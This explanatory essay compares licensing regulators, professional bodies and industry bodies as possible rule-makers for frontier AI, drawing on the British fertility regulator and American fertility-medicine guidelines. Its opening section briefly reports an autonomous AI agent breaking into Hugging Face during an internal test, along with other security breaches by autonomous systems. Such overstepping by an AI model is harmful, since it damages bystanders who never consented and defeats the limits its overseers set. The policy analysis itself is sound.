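# Who Should Set Binding Rules for Frontier AI: Licensing Regulators, Professional Bodies or Industry Bodies

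## What it means to set a binding rule, and who can do it

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the few firms that develop them. Developers train these models on very large amounts of text, code and other data, and people use them for many tasks, from writing software to explaining a blood test. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) define a frontier model as a highly capable one that could also have abilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety, such as helping a non-expert make a biological weapon. They include abilities a model might have because many precautions have to be in place before anyone knows what a new model can do. They concede that their definition is too imprecise for a statute, and legislators have since turned to measurable criteria. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill that the Office of Rep.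 Trahan (2026) summarised in July, sets the threshold at 10²⁶ computing operations in training.

Writing rules for these firms is hard, most obviously because outsiders know less than the firms do. In *New rules?*, a study of lessons for AI regulators from medicines, finance and climate policy, Smakman and Davies (2024) observe that developers routinely treat their training data and design choices as proprietary and may refuse to share them. Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, work from the assumption that regulators have limited expertise and limited access to information. Even developers may be wrong about their own products, because dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly and escape notice, as Anderljung, Barnhart and their co-authors stress.

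Developers also revise their models every few weeks or months. In early December 2026, the newsletter writer thezvi judged in *AI #197* that OpenAI's newest model, GPT-6.2 Astra, had become more intelligent but less useful in many ways. If a revision can improve a model in some respects and worsen it in others, testing one version does not establish how the next will behave. Legislation moves more slowly. Most measures in the SAFE AI Act, a draft bill from the same weeks, would take effect only after 18 months, a delay that Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, call the bill's biggest problem.

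Frontier AI can also harm bystanders, who cannot complain, sue under a contract or leave as customers can. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face. Hugging Face, a platform where developers share open models, had not agreed to be a target. The break-in began inside one of OpenAI's internal tests and involved a model that OpenAI had not released, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

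### The four jobs inside "setting the rules"

"Setting the rules" covers four separate jobs: drafting a rule, giving it legal force so that it becomes an obligation, applying it to individual cases (for instance, deciding whether a model passed a test), and punishing breaches.

A rule is binding if anyone who breaks it faces a penalty they cannot decline. A guideline is a published standard of good practice that binds only if someone else, such as a court or an insurer, enforces it. A body that only drafts standards therefore produces guidelines, even if it words them strictly.

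One body can hold all four jobs, or several can share them. Two of the jobs have no holder under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (last row of the table), a pledge that six technology companies signed on 29 September 2026. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that the Accord has no formal enforcement mechanism.

| Arrangement | Drafts the rule | Gives it legal force | Applies it to a case | Punishes a breach |
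|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator with full powers | The regulator | The regulator, under powers that a legislature delegated | The regulator | The regulator |
| Industry body under a supervising agency | The industry body | The agency, by approving the rule | The industry body | The industry body, with appeal to the agency |
| Professional guideline in a negligence case | The professional body | A court | The court | The court, through damages |
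| White House Accord | The administration and the companies | Nobody | Company teams, outside auditors, board committees | Nobody, formally |

Separating the jobs helps because each difficulty of frontier AI affects some jobs more than others. Inside knowledge is most useful for drafting a sensible test and running it. Protecting bystanders depends mainly on making the rule binding and punishing violations, since a firm has little reason to penalise itself for harming a stranger. A legislature could in principle use developers' expertise in drafting without giving them any control over penalties. Dividing the jobs also has drawbacks. An agency that cannot draft rules depends on the competence and good faith of whoever can, and a drafter without enforcement powers may find that nobody applies its rules.

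### Three kinds of rule-maker

A *statutory regulator* is a public body created by legislation, which also sets its powers and limits. Officials and appointees run it, and it has no members who could resign. Depending on the statute, it can refuse or withdraw a licence, impose a fine or start a prosecution. The British fertility regulator is an example.

A *professional body* is an association of individual practitioners that sets standards of conduct and competence for them. Its authority comes from its members' consent, and its usual sanctions are censure and expulsion. Expulsion is only as serious as the loss of membership's benefits. If the law lets people practise without belonging, an expelled member can keep working, and the body's standards are guidelines under the definition above.

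An *industry body* is an association of firms that sets standards for its members. Its authority also rests on consent, and a firm that dislikes a ruling can leave. This changes when a statute gives the body power to make and enforce rules under a government agency that approves them and hears appeals. The body is then called a self-regulatory organisation, or SRO. American stockbroking has SROs, and some proposals would copy the model for frontier AI.

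These rule-makers can coexist, so the practical choice is often which body should lead on which job. Smakman and Davies use "regulation" only for statutory rules. They place professional norms, standards and non-binding commitments in a wider system of governance, where statutory rules can encourage professional norms to form.

Some bodies don't fit these definitions neatly. In the US, state statutes create medical boards that can take away a doctor's licence, yet doctors hold most of the seats. Such a board has the membership of a professional body but the authority and sanctions of a statutory regulator. It should be classed as a regulator, because a doctor who loses a licence cannot escape the loss by resigning from anything. The membership still matters for capture, the tendency of a rule-maker to serve those it regulates rather than the public. North Carolina's dental board, which had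 a majority of practising dentists, told people who were not dentists to stop selling teeth whitening. In 2015 the US Supreme Court held that a board controlled by active practitioners has no immunity from antitrust law unless the state actively supervises it.

A technical standard can become binding without any change to its text. Engineers from several firms might agree on a way to test a product and publish it as a guideline, and a statute might later require every manufacturer to follow it. The private body wrote the rule and the legislature made it binding, so neither set it alone. If the statute names a dated edition of the standard, the legislature keeps control, but the rule can become outdated. If it refers to the standard as amended from time to time, the private body can change the law by revising its own document. This choice would be difficult for frontier AI. Anderljung and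 colleagues want safety standards to come from a process with many participants and to change quickly, with government making sure that developers comply, and quick revision favours the open-ended reference.

A voluntary public pledge is the hardest kind of commitment to classify. Under the Accord, the signatories promised internal controls on their models, teams to check those controls, outside auditors, and a board committee to act on the audits. President Trump called the pact "morally binding". At a meeting on 3 December, the companies agreed to have an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to aim for a first board review by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). A company that missed those dates would have broken a promise but, at first sight, would face no consequences.

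Existing law may still supply a penalty. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, can act against deceptive business practices, which may include false public assurances. It has an open investigation of several AI companies, but according to Baker Botts that followed a run of security breaches by autonomous systems, so nobody yet knows whether a missed audit would count as deception. The government can also apply cruder pressure. The libertarian Cato Institute's *We’re Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* cites Emil Michael, vice chair of the White House task force on the subject, as saying that the government would probably impose export controls again on a company that does not "cooperate". A company cannot opt out of such a penalty, but no written rule accompanies the threat, and the company cannot tell what would satisfy the government. The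 Accord is best classed as a guideline, though its signatories may not feel free to ignore it.

### What a licence attaches to

A licence is permission to do something that would otherwise be unlawful. It can cover a person, a firm, a product or a single use, and the effects differ a good deal. "Licensing AI" can therefore mean several policies, though people argue about it as if it were one.

A doctor's licence attaches to a person, certifying competence and following the doctor from one employer to the next. A bank charter attaches to a firm. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) describes Representative Jayapal's proposal to apply this model to AI. Congress itself would decide whether to charter any AI company valued at $1 billion or more, smaller companies would apply to a new federal authority, and each charter would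 need fresh approval every ten years. A licence can also attach to a product, as with medicines in Britain, where a company may sell a new drug once regulators have judged it safe and effective. Finally, a licence can attach to a use. The British fertility regulator, for example, approves embryo testing for one inherited condition at a time.

None of these four fits a general-purpose model neatly. A company's charter stays valid through every model update but gives the regulator little information about any particular model. A product licence requires the regulator to examine the model itself, but someone must then decide how large a revision has to be before it counts as a new product. Licensing by use is difficult because a general-purpose model has so many uses, and Smakman and Davies stress the finding that the same system can perform drastically differently in another setting. Licensing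 the engineers would address individual competence and conscience, though no single engineer decides what a frontier model becomes. Jayapal's framework combines two of the four by requiring both a company charter and federal approval of each high-risk system.

The moment at which a product needs its licence matters as well. Anderljung and her or his co-authors 

consider a licence for deployment and possibly for development too. A licence that a firm needs only at public release would not have touched the Hugging Face break-in, which involved an unreleased model. The SAFE draft would have government evaluators test models before internal use as well. Developers have not always opposed such ideas: CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* recalls that OpenAI openly advocated licensing for powerful frontier models in 2023.

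### Rules before release and liability after harm

Every licence works in advance, whereas liability works after someone suffers harm and sues, when a court decides whether the developer must pay. In a negligence case, the court measures the developer's conduct against a standard of care, the level of caution the law expects. The prospect of paying damages is supposed to make firms careful without officials telling them how.

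The economist Steven Shavell set out the classic comparison of liability and regulation in 1984. Liability works well when the firm knows more about the risk than a regulator does, because it lets the firm choose the precautions. It works badly when the harm could exceed what the firm can pay, or when the firm is likely to escape a lawsuit. Shavell also considered administrative costs, which tend to favour liability because courts act only when harm occurs.

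For frontier AI, these considerations conflict. Developers' superior knowledge favours liability, but no damages award can make a firm pay in full for a catastrophe larger than its assets. Victims may also struggle to sue because, as Smakman and Davies point out, they do not always have the information or access they need to seek redress. Liability could do much to control ordinary harms, but it looks too weak to be the only control on catastrophic ones.

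Several drafters in Congress have combined regulation with liability. The SAFE draft would combine safety standards before release with liability for a model's unintended actions against third parties. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators want both a duty of care for AI firms and a federal power to block unsafe models.

### Precise rules and broad principles

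Whoever drafts a rule must also decide how specific to make it. Schuett and colleagues give "frontier AI systems should be safe and secure" as an example of a broad principle. A precise rule would require developers to evaluate their models for dangerous capabilities under a named protocol. Precise rules give developers certainty and are easier to enforce, but they go out of date and encourage box-ticking. Principles adapt better and suit a regulator that does not yet know which conduct would serve its purpose, but they provide less certainty and cost more to enforce. Most real requirements fall between the two, and one regime can combine them.

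The AI Kill Switch Act, a House bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown, illustrates the risk of writing rules too precisely. Its sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. Broadband Breakfast reports that the bill covers only systems that a company offers to others, and only incidents outside structured testing. Read literally, it would seem not to cover that breach. A principle against endangering other people's systems would have covered it, but a developer could not have known in advance exactly what the principle required.

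For frontier AI, Schuett and his co-authors recommend starting mostly with principles, having regulators and third parties closely oversee how developers comply, and building expertise in government so that the regime can become more rule-based over time. They state their assumptions, including that regulators are better at judging whether a company's practices are adequate than at writing detailed rules, and that developers can cope with uncertainty. They accept that a reader who rejects these assumptions may prefer more rules from the start. They also assume that developers' incentives do not match the public interest, which makes close oversight essential to their advice. A vague principle shifts power from the body that writes it to the body that applies it, so it constrains developers very little if they apply it to themselves.

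### The position in early December 2026

No federal statute in the United States licenses frontier models. The mandatory proposals in Congress had not become law when Tam surveyed them in November in *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed in June, set up voluntary testing, and a clause quoted in Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) denies authority for any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, nevertheless describes the result as a de facto licensing system, and the administration had not published its framework by mid-October. California already requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents, and New York's act takes effect in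 January 2027. Three rival federal plans await the new Congress. The MONITOR Act would require approval before release, the SAFE draft would set safety standards and let the Commerce Secretary block a model, and the reworked FRONTIER Act would impose no binding federal safety standards. Democrats will hold both chambers from January, but Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that it is still unclear what form their work on AI will take, and some incoming committee leaders are already lobbying against a select panel on AI to protect their own jurisdictions.

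## Licensing case by case: the British fertility regulator

Since 1991, every British clinic that creates human embryos outside the body has needed a licence from a public body, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA). The HFEA also licenses embryo research. For a few procedures, it approves each use separately, such as each disease that embryos may be tested for. This makes it a clear example of a statutory regulator that approves practices one at a time.

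### Why Parliament created a public body

In vitro fertilisation (IVF) means fertilising an egg in a laboratory and placing the embryo in the womb. The first IVF baby was born in England in 1978. Four years later, the government asked a committee chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock what the law should allow. Its 1984 report recommended that scientists be allowed to study embryos for up to 14 days after fertilisation, and that a new statutory authority license both research and treatment.

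Doctors already answered to other bodies for bad treatment, so safety alone would hardly have required a new authority. But medical expertise could not settle whether anyone should make, study and discard human embryos at all. Three of the Warnock committee's sixteen members opposed all embryo research. *HFEA Chief Executive, Peter Thompson, on the special status of the embryo* describes the majority's compromise. Warnock thought an embryo deserved more protection than any other human cells because it has the potential to become a person.

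That protection falls between what tissue gets and what a person gets, so it was bound to leave people on both sides unhappy. It was a political settlement, and doctors had no better claim than anyone else to write or apply it. Warnock therefore wanted a lay chair and substantial lay membership. The 1990 Act bars doctors and embryo researchers from the chair and limits them to fewer than half of the other seats. Eight of the twelve members at the May 2026 meeting were lay, according to the minutes in the HFEA's *Authority meeting* (2026).

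Parliament took six years to legislate. In 1985 the House of Commons voted by a large majority for a bill to ban embryo research, but the bill ran out of time. That year the Medical Research Council, a public research funder, and the Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists, the specialists' professional body, set up a Voluntary Licensing Authority, later renamed the Interim Licensing Authority. It had lay members, visited clinics and approved their work against its own guidelines. Clinics could legally work without its approval. The 1990 Act made licences compulsory and unlicensed work a crime, and the HFEA took over the following year.

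### What Parliament fixed and what it left to the regulator

No licence can lift the prohibitions that Parliament wrote into the Act. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics, an independent ethics body, explains that researchers may not keep an embryo beyond 14 days or the appearance of the "primitive streak" (an early sign of the developing body), whichever comes first. Clinics may not select a child's sex for social reasons, and they may test embryos only for purposes on a statutory list. The HFEA's *Minutes of the Authority meeting on 25 September 2025* (2025) record that, when the Authority discussed that list, its head of policy advised that no "best interest" test applies. Even a test that would clearly help a family is unlawful if Parliament did not list its purpose.

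Within those limits, a clinic needs a licence to create, store or test embryos, and a laboratory needs one for each research project. Every clinic must have a "person responsible", who is accountable for everything the clinic does and cannot delegate that responsibility. The HFEA can license a clinic for up to five years but typically limits licences to four, because the Act also requires it to inspect the premises at least every two years (HFEA, *Modernising fertility law*, 2023).

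Some uses need approval beyond the clinic's licence. A clinic licensed to test embryos may look only for inherited conditions that the HFEA's Statutory Approvals Committee has accepted. The committee also decides, patient by patient, whether to allow mitochondrial donation, which replaces faulty DNA that a mother would otherwise pass on.

The HFEA also publishes a code of practice, now in its ninth edition. Breaching the code is not an offence in itself, but a committee can take a breach into account when deciding on a clinic's licence. Licence conditions, however, bind clinics directly. One forbids them to transfer an embryo after a genetic test that the HFEA has not expressly authorised.

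Inspectors check whether clinics comply. They carried out 88 inspections in the year to March 2025, according to the HFEA's *Minutes of the Authority meeting on 19 November 2025* (2025), and in the following year whistleblowing, complaints and other concerns led to 11 extra inspections. An executive panel makes most routine licensing decisions. In May 2026 it renewed an established Manchester clinic's licence for four years and gave a new London clinic a two-year licence. A committee of Authority members handles research applications, among other matters, and that month it granted the Francis Crick Institute a one-year licence for a new project.

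Clinics' fees supply 95% of the HFEA's income, and the amount varies with how much treatment clinics provide. This arrangement carries less risk of regulatory capture than it might seem to, because the fees are compulsory, ministers must approve any increase, and a clinic that dislikes a ruling cannot switch to a rival regulator. The more practical risk is a shortage of funds. Lower fee income than expected left the HFEA with an unaudited deficit of £299,000 for 2025–26.

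### One application from clinic to decision

On 27 May 2025 the Statutory Approvals Committee considered a request from a clinic in Exeter to test embryos for 17-beta hydroxysteroid dehydrogenase III deficiency, so that it could avoid transferring an affected one. In this rare disorder the testes make too little testosterone. Genetically male children may be born with female or ambiguous genitals, and those raised as girls can develop male features at puberty.

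Five members took the decision, with a specialist adviser and a lawyer present. The minutes, the HFEA's *Statutory Approvals Committee* (2025), list what they had in front of them:

- the clinic's application and its later comments;
- a review by an outside expert;
- a statement from Genetic Alliance UK, a patients' organisation, about how the condition affects patients, families and carers;
- the record of a 2010 decision on a similar disorder.

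The committee followed a decision tree. It confirmed that the clinic had the right licence and experience, and that the condition was not yet on the approved list. It then considered the risk of inheritance. If both parents carry the faulty gene, an embryo has a one in four chance of inheriting two copies. Since the serious effects occur in genetic males, the chance of an affected child is about one in eight.

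The law requires a particular risk that the embryo has the abnormality, and a significant risk that a person with it will have or develop a serious disability, illness or other medical condition. The committee judges seriousness by the worst symptoms. Here it weighed repeated and painful surgery, lifelong hormone treatment, impaired fertility, a raised risk of testicular cancer and the psychological burden. It approved testing the embryos, then decided separately that the clinic could establish their sex, which Parliament allows only where a serious condition is related to sex.

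The expert could estimate how often the faulty gene causes symptoms, but whether those symptoms justify rejecting an embryo is a value judgement. The lay members' views and the patients' statement count as much as the scientific evidence in that judgement.

The chair signed the minutes three weeks after the meeting, but they do not record when the clinic applied. The committee meets monthly. Applications for embryo testing rose from 45 to 84 in the year to March 2026, and the chief executive reported that the HFEA had processed them all with minimal delay. Officials had warned the previous September that the schedule had no room for more meetings.

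Each approval covers a condition, so it does not have to be repeated for the next couple. The list now has more than 2,000 conditions, and the HFEA is reviewing all of them because better treatment may mean that some no longer count as serious enough. In May 2026 it also agreed to withdraw a blanket approval for "various" chromosome rearrangements.

This workload is manageable because each application concerns one disease and one legal test. A general-purpose AI model would be harder to divide into such narrow cases because it has many uses and is revised often.

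### Mitochondrial donation: permission for each patient

Mitochondria, the structures that supply a cell with energy, carry a little DNA of their own, which children inherit from their mothers. Faults in this DNA can cause severe disease. In pronuclear transfer, embryologists move the parents' nuclear DNA from a fertilised egg into a donor's fertilised egg with healthy mitochondria.

Parliament made the treatment lawful in 2015. According to BioNews, a newsletter on fertility and genetics, the HFEA approved it for "cautious clinical use" in 2016 and licensed a single clinic, in Newcastle, in 2017. Each patient also needs her own approval. The HFEA's committee had approved 35 patients by 1 July 2025, according to Karmactive's *Eight Healthy Babies Born Using Three-Person DNA*.

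Newcastle Hospitals' *Eight babies born mitochondrial donation treatment* reports that eight of the 22 patients who had the procedure became pregnant. At the time of reporting, eight babies had been born and one further pregnancy was under way. Faulty mitochondrial DNA in the babies ranged from undetectable to 16%, well below the roughly 80% at which disease appears. These figures are encouraging, but the children are few and young, and the Act does not require clinics to follow them up in the long term.

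The moral objection remains even when the medical results are good. BioEdge, a bioethics site critical of the practice, highlighted figures that an MP had obtained from the HFEA when 32 patients had been approved. Clinicians had created 317 embryos for them and transferred 24. People who regard an embryo as a human life will give more weight to the other 293 than to the medical results.

### How well the regime adapts

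The HFEA can respond to new science without waiting for Parliament, where the Act gives it discretion. Genome sequencing, for example, now gives clinics far more information than they set out to find. In September 2025 the Authority decided by a clear majority that clinics may use additional findings if both the original test and the extra information serve a permitted purpose. Members were still discussing draft guidance the following May, and asked to see the wording on additional conditions before it went to clinics.

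The HFEA has no such freedom where Parliament wrote the details into law. The 2015 regulations name two techniques for mitochondrial donation. *The regulation of scientific developments*, an HFEA discussion paper for its legal advisory group, points out that clinics could not use a better third technique if scientists developed one. The paper also says that the HFEA reviews a newly approved treatment process after two years, but has no clear power to set the standard of evidence that clinics must send it, and no explicit options between authorising a process and banning it.

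The HFEA sets out its main complaints in a briefing for peers, the HFEA's *House of Lords debate* (2026). It dates the last amendment of the Act to 2008 and says that its way of regulating has not changed since 1990. Back then the National Health Service or the clinicians themselves typically owned a clinic. Today patients pay privately for 73% of treatment, and many clinics belong to large commercial groups. The HFEA wants three powers that it lacks:

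- **Fines.** It can suspend or remove a licence, but a closed clinic disrupts treatment for patients who did nothing wrong. It has no financial penalty for breaches that deserve something milder.
- **Online services.** Its powers are tied to licensed premises. A company can sell fertility services online, send patients to a licensed clinic for the procedures that legally require one, and stay outside the HFEA's reach.
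- **Oversight according to risk.** It must inspect a clinic with an excellent record as often as the Act demands, which leaves less time for poor performers.

The HFEA also has weak control over "add-ons", extra treatments that clinics sell alongside IVF. It rates the evidence for them but cannot stop a clinic from offering a poorly rated one to patients who have been told the risks. The Department of Health and Social Care's *Independent review of the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA)* (2023) found that some clinics still routinely offered red-rated add-ons.

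The HFEA began to argue publicly for specific reforms in 2020 and published 15 proposals in 2023, but the government's legislative programme of May 2026 included none of them. The HFEA was not a neutral party, since it was asking for more power, but the independent review agreed that most of its proposals would improve regulation. The review also found that ministers could make some of the changes, including changes to inspection, by an order under existing legislation, so the Act's rigidity explains only part of the delay.

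Most of the powers the HFEA lacks are not specific to regulating embryos. A legislature creating a regulator for frontier AI could grant graduated penalties and flexible inspection at the start, and define the regulator's remit by the service a company provides, wherever the company provides it. The legislature would also have to pay for expertise. The HFEA told its members in November 2025 that it cannot assess the algorithms in the AI tools clinics now use and relies on the medicines regulator to do so.

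Embryo models show another way science can outgrow a statute. Researchers grow them from stem cells to imitate early embryos, and the Act does not cover them. A voluntary code has applied since 2024. The Nuffield Council supports the code as a first step but doubts it will be enough in the long run. It also opposes treating the models as embryos, because a similar legal interpretation in Australia effectively halted the research. It wants Parliament to define the models separately and ban implanting them.

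### The dispute over polygenic screening

A polygenic score adds up many small genetic influences to estimate whether someone is more likely than average to develop a disease such as diabetes. Some American companies offer these scores for embryos. Thompson, in *PGT-P is not lawful in the UK, is not supported by evidence*, argues that British clinics may not use them. The Act permits testing for a serious condition only where there is a particular risk. Thompson takes this to mean that the patients or their families are known carriers, so a slightly raised score does not qualify. He says the Authority confirmed this view at a meeting in September 2025. The minutes of that meeting do not mention polygenic screening by name, but the May 2026 minutes do, and they add that such a test does not identify a particular gene, chromosome or mitochondrial abnormality.

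A reply in BioNews objects on legal grounds that the Act does not generally require a technique to be clinically proven, and that clinics may already test embryos for abnormal numbers of chromosomes without any family history of disease. Both points are fair, but neither makes polygenic screening a permitted purpose. Chromosome testing is lawful because Parliament separately allowed tests for abnormalities that may prevent a live birth.

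The HFEA has described this part of the law incorrectly before. In 2022 it announced that embryo selection was legal only to avoid serious inherited illness. Hitchcock questioned this statement in *Lawfully running a red light* (2022), and BioNews published a correction acknowledging that he was right about chromosome testing. The HFEA seems to have the better legal argument on polygenic screening, but that doesn't settle whether the ban is good policy. Both Thompson and his critic say that any change in the law is up to Parliament.

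Enforcement will be difficult in any case. BioNews' *UK couples sending embryo data to USA for PGT-P* reports that some patients have obtained their embryos' genetic data and sent it to American companies for scoring. Thompson accepts that couples may seek such testing abroad, but says British clinics must not use the results to choose an embryo. An inspector would struggle to prove why a clinic picked one of two apparently healthy embryos. The HFEA maintains that patients have no automatic right to the raw data. The reply disputes this, and notes that neither the courts nor the data protection regulator has given definitive guidance.

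### The case for keeping the present protections

Defenders of the current law can point to a good record. In 2024–25 clinics carried out more than 100,000 cycles of treatment, storage or donation, with incidents in fewer than 1% of them. About one in 32 British births now follows IVF, although Parliament once came close to banning research in the field. The Nuffield Council, which favours targeted reform, says the Act has lasted because of the ethical foundations that Warnock laid.

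They can also defend the slowness. A committee of both Houses examined the present rules on embryo testing before Parliament passed them. If the HFEA could add a new purpose for testing whenever it saw a benefit, a small appointed board would settle the moral question that the Act reserves for elected members. There is also a medical argument for caution. The HFEA's scientific advisers concluded that polygenic screening would probably leave patients with fewer embryos to transfer, because clinics would reject some that would have been healthy at birth.

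People who donate embryos to research must currently agree to each named project, and the HFEA would like them to be able to consent more broadly. Mondaq's *House Of Lords Debate On Fertility Treatment Regulation* records the view that patients under intense stress should consider each step separately, and the worry that donors might later find their embryos had been used in research they had not anticipated.

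The HFEA shares part of this position, since it wants the embryo to keep its special status in law. Fines and risk-based inspections would not threaten that status, but they are governed by the same Act as the moral settlement, and a bill to amend one part gives MPs a chance to reopen the rest. In 2008 MPs used the fertility bill to force votes on the time limit for abortion. That experience may make ministers reluctant to give the HFEA a power to fine.

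## Guidelines from a professional society: American fertility medicine

No national body in the United States licenses fertility clinics or decides which treatments they may offer. The only federal statute written for IVF, passed in 1992, mainly requires clinics to report their results to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). States license doctors, but many have no law on fertility treatment itself. The American Society for Reproductive Medicine (ASRM), a professional body, publishes guidelines that cover much of what the law does not. Its affiliate, the Society for Assisted Reproductive Technology (SART), an association of clinics, collects its members' results and expects them to follow ASRM's advice.

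ASRM has called IVF one of the most highly regulated areas of American medicine. Frith and Blyth (2014), in *Assisted reproductive technology in the USA*, reply that regulation is adequate only if someone can enforce it, and that ASRM's guidelines are essentially voluntary. The number of embryos that doctors place in the womb at once is a useful test of this disagreement. An extra embryo can raise the chance of pregnancy from that attempt but also makes twins or triplets more likely, and multiple pregnancy is the main health risk of IVF for mothers and babies. Several countries have tried to reduce multiple pregnancies by different means and have published the results.

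### How ASRM writes a guideline

ASRM's medical guidance is drafted by its Practice Committee, a group of fertility specialists, and a separate Ethics Committee deals with moral questions. Members can comment on a draft before the board approves it and the society's journal publishes it. Some documents are based on a systematic review of published studies. Others are "committee opinions", in which the specialists combine the available studies with their own judgement. The limits on embryo numbers are in a committee opinion that draws on results clinics report to SART.

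The committee can revise its advice without waiting for a legislature. In 1999 it recommended transferring at most three embryos to women under 35, four to women aged 35 to 40, and five to older women. By 2013 it was telling doctors to consider transferring a single embryo to women under 35, and never more than two. It updated the advice again in 2017 and 2021. In 2026 ASRM published an opinion on artificial intelligence in the IVF laboratory, a subject on which the British regulator says it lacks expertise.

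ASRM's documents usually carry a notice that they are not the only approved standard of practice and that a patient's needs may justify another plan. This lets a doctor depart from the guidelines when an unusual patient needs different treatment, but it also gives a doctor who ignored the limit an argument to use in court.

The society has wanted its guidelines to remain voluntary. Frith and Blyth report that in 2010 it rejected the idea of a law requiring specialists to follow them, because it thought the field already had enough regulation. ASRM and SART also opposed a New York bill that would have capped each donor's offspring at ten and set up a state donor registry. A professional body that writes standards may therefore lobby against making them compulsory.

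### What can force a clinic to comply

Since ASRM cannot close a clinic, its guidelines depend on other pressures:

- SART monitors its members' multiple-birth rates and inspects a clinic that departs from the national average without good reason. It can end the clinic's membership, but the clinic may stay open.
- A state medical board that wants to revoke a licence has to show that the doctor fell below an acceptable standard, and its experts can cite ASRM's limits as evidence.
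- A patient can sue for negligence, and her lawyers can use the guideline in the same way. But a patient who asked for two embryos and has healthy twins has no reason to sue. Most American courts also refuse a claim by a child that amounts to a complaint about having been born.
- An insurer can refuse to pay for a transfer that exceeds the guideline, provided the patient has insurance for IVF. Only 15 states required such cover when Tobias, Sharara and colleagues (2016), in *Promoting the use of elective single embryo transfer in clinical practice*, reviewed the subject.
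- The CDC publishes each clinic's results and names clinics that do not report. It learns of almost all treatment this way: in 2015, 35 of 499 clinics failed to report, but they were mostly small, and Sunderam, Kissin and colleagues (2018), in *Assisted Reproductive Technology Surveillance*, estimate that the data still covered 98% of procedures.

Publishing results can also have bad effects. Patients tend to choose clinics with high success rates, which gives clinics a reason to transfer more embryos or leave difficult cases out of their figures. Frith and Blyth cite an analysis in which some clinics excluded treatment cycles begun by women over 38, reported better pregnancy rates and increased their market share by about 20%.

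### The Suleman octuplets

In July 2008 Michael Kamrava, a fertility doctor in Beverly Hills, placed twelve embryos in the womb of Nadya Suleman. She was 33 and already had six children, all conceived through IVF treatment at his clinic. The American Society for Reproductive Medicine's limit for a woman of her age was two embryos. On 26 January 2009 she gave birth to eight babies, all of whom survived.

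The transfer did not need approval, so nobody had a chance to stop it. The CDC's figures for Kamrava's clinic were already public and showed one of the lowest success rates in the country, but no authority had to act on them. Suleman paid for the treatment herself, so no insurer could refuse to cover it.

ASRM expelled Kamrava in the autumn of 2009, about nine months after the births, but he still had his medical licence. Around the end of that year California's medical board accused him of gross negligence, and it later added the cases of two other patients. An administrative judge proposed probation, but the board revoked his licence from July 2011, three years after the transfer. Suleman did not sue him.

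The guideline gave ASRM grounds to expel Kamrava and gave the board's experts a limit to compare with the twelve embryos he had transferred. But only the board had the statutory power to stop him from practising, and it took much longer than ASRM to reach a decision. A 2009 Missouri bill would have made ASRM's limits law, but it did not pass.

### Counting births and counting babies

Comparing British and American multiple birth rates can easily mislead, because the published rates often count different things. British figures count a pair of twins as one birth, while the CDC's best-known figure counts them as two babies. The HFEA's *Multiple births policy* (2012), for example, defines its target as a share of a clinic's "birth events".

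The American data for 2015 in Sunderam and colleagues' report can be expressed either way:

1. Clinics reported 59,334 deliveries, of which 11,649 were multiple. As a share of births, that is 11,649 ÷ 59,334 = 19.6%.
2. The other 47,685 deliveries produced one baby each. Clinics reported 71,152 babies altogether, so 71,152 − 47,685 = 23,467 babies came from multiple deliveries.
3. As a share of babies, that is 23,467 ÷ 71,152 = 33.0%.

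The same treatments therefore give a rate of 20% or 33%. (The CDC's headline figure for 2015 is 35.3% because it covers babies born in that calendar year, most of them from treatment in 2014.)

If nearly all multiple births are twins and a share *b* of babies come from multiple births, then about *b* ÷ (2 − *b*) of births are multiple. In 2009, 47% of American IVF babies came from multiple births, which converts to 0.47 ÷ 1.53, or about 31% of births. In Britain that year, 24% of IVF births were multiple. Comparing 47% with 24% makes the gap look more than three times as wide as it was.

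### Twenty-five years of embryo transfers

In America, triplets became rare before twins did. The American Society for Reproductive Medicine (ASRM) credits self-policing with an 80% drop in triplet births between 1999 and 2007. Twins remained common because doctors still usually transferred two embryos. The average number of embryos per transfer to a younger patient fell from 2.1 in 2009 to 1.6 in 2015. In 2015, only 35% of transfers to women under 35 were elective single transfers, in which the doctor has several embryos to choose from and transfers one.

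The change since then has been much larger. According to ASRM's *For the First Time, More Than 100,000 Babies Born Through IVF* (2026), elective single transfers made up about 79% of the total in 2024, and twins accounted for 2.6% of births. Those figures cover only SART's members, which reported 97,549 treatment cycles that led to a birth and 100,158 babies. The small difference between the two totals confirms that the 2.6% is a share of births rather than babies. CDC data for 2022 also show a small difference, with about 94,000 deliveries and 98,300 babies.

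Set side by side as shares of births, the two countries' rates look like this:

| Treatment year | United Kingdom | United States |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 24% | about 31% (converted from babies) |
| 2014 (UK), 2015 (US) | 14.4% | 19.6% |
| 2024 | 3.2% (preliminary) | about 2.6% (SART members) |

Between the years in the last two rows, the British rate first fell below 10% in 2017 and reached 6% in 2019, according to the HFEA's *Multiple births in fertility treatment 2019*. The 2024 figure is from the HFEA's *Fertility treatment 2024* (2026). America's rate is now slightly lower than Britain's, but the difference is too small to mean much because the British figure is preliminary and some clinics are missing from the American data.

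The federal part of the American record became less secure in April 2025, when the government laid off the small CDC team that compiled it. ASRM refers questions about the CDC's plans for the 2023 and 2024 data to the government.

### The licence condition that the HFEA gave up

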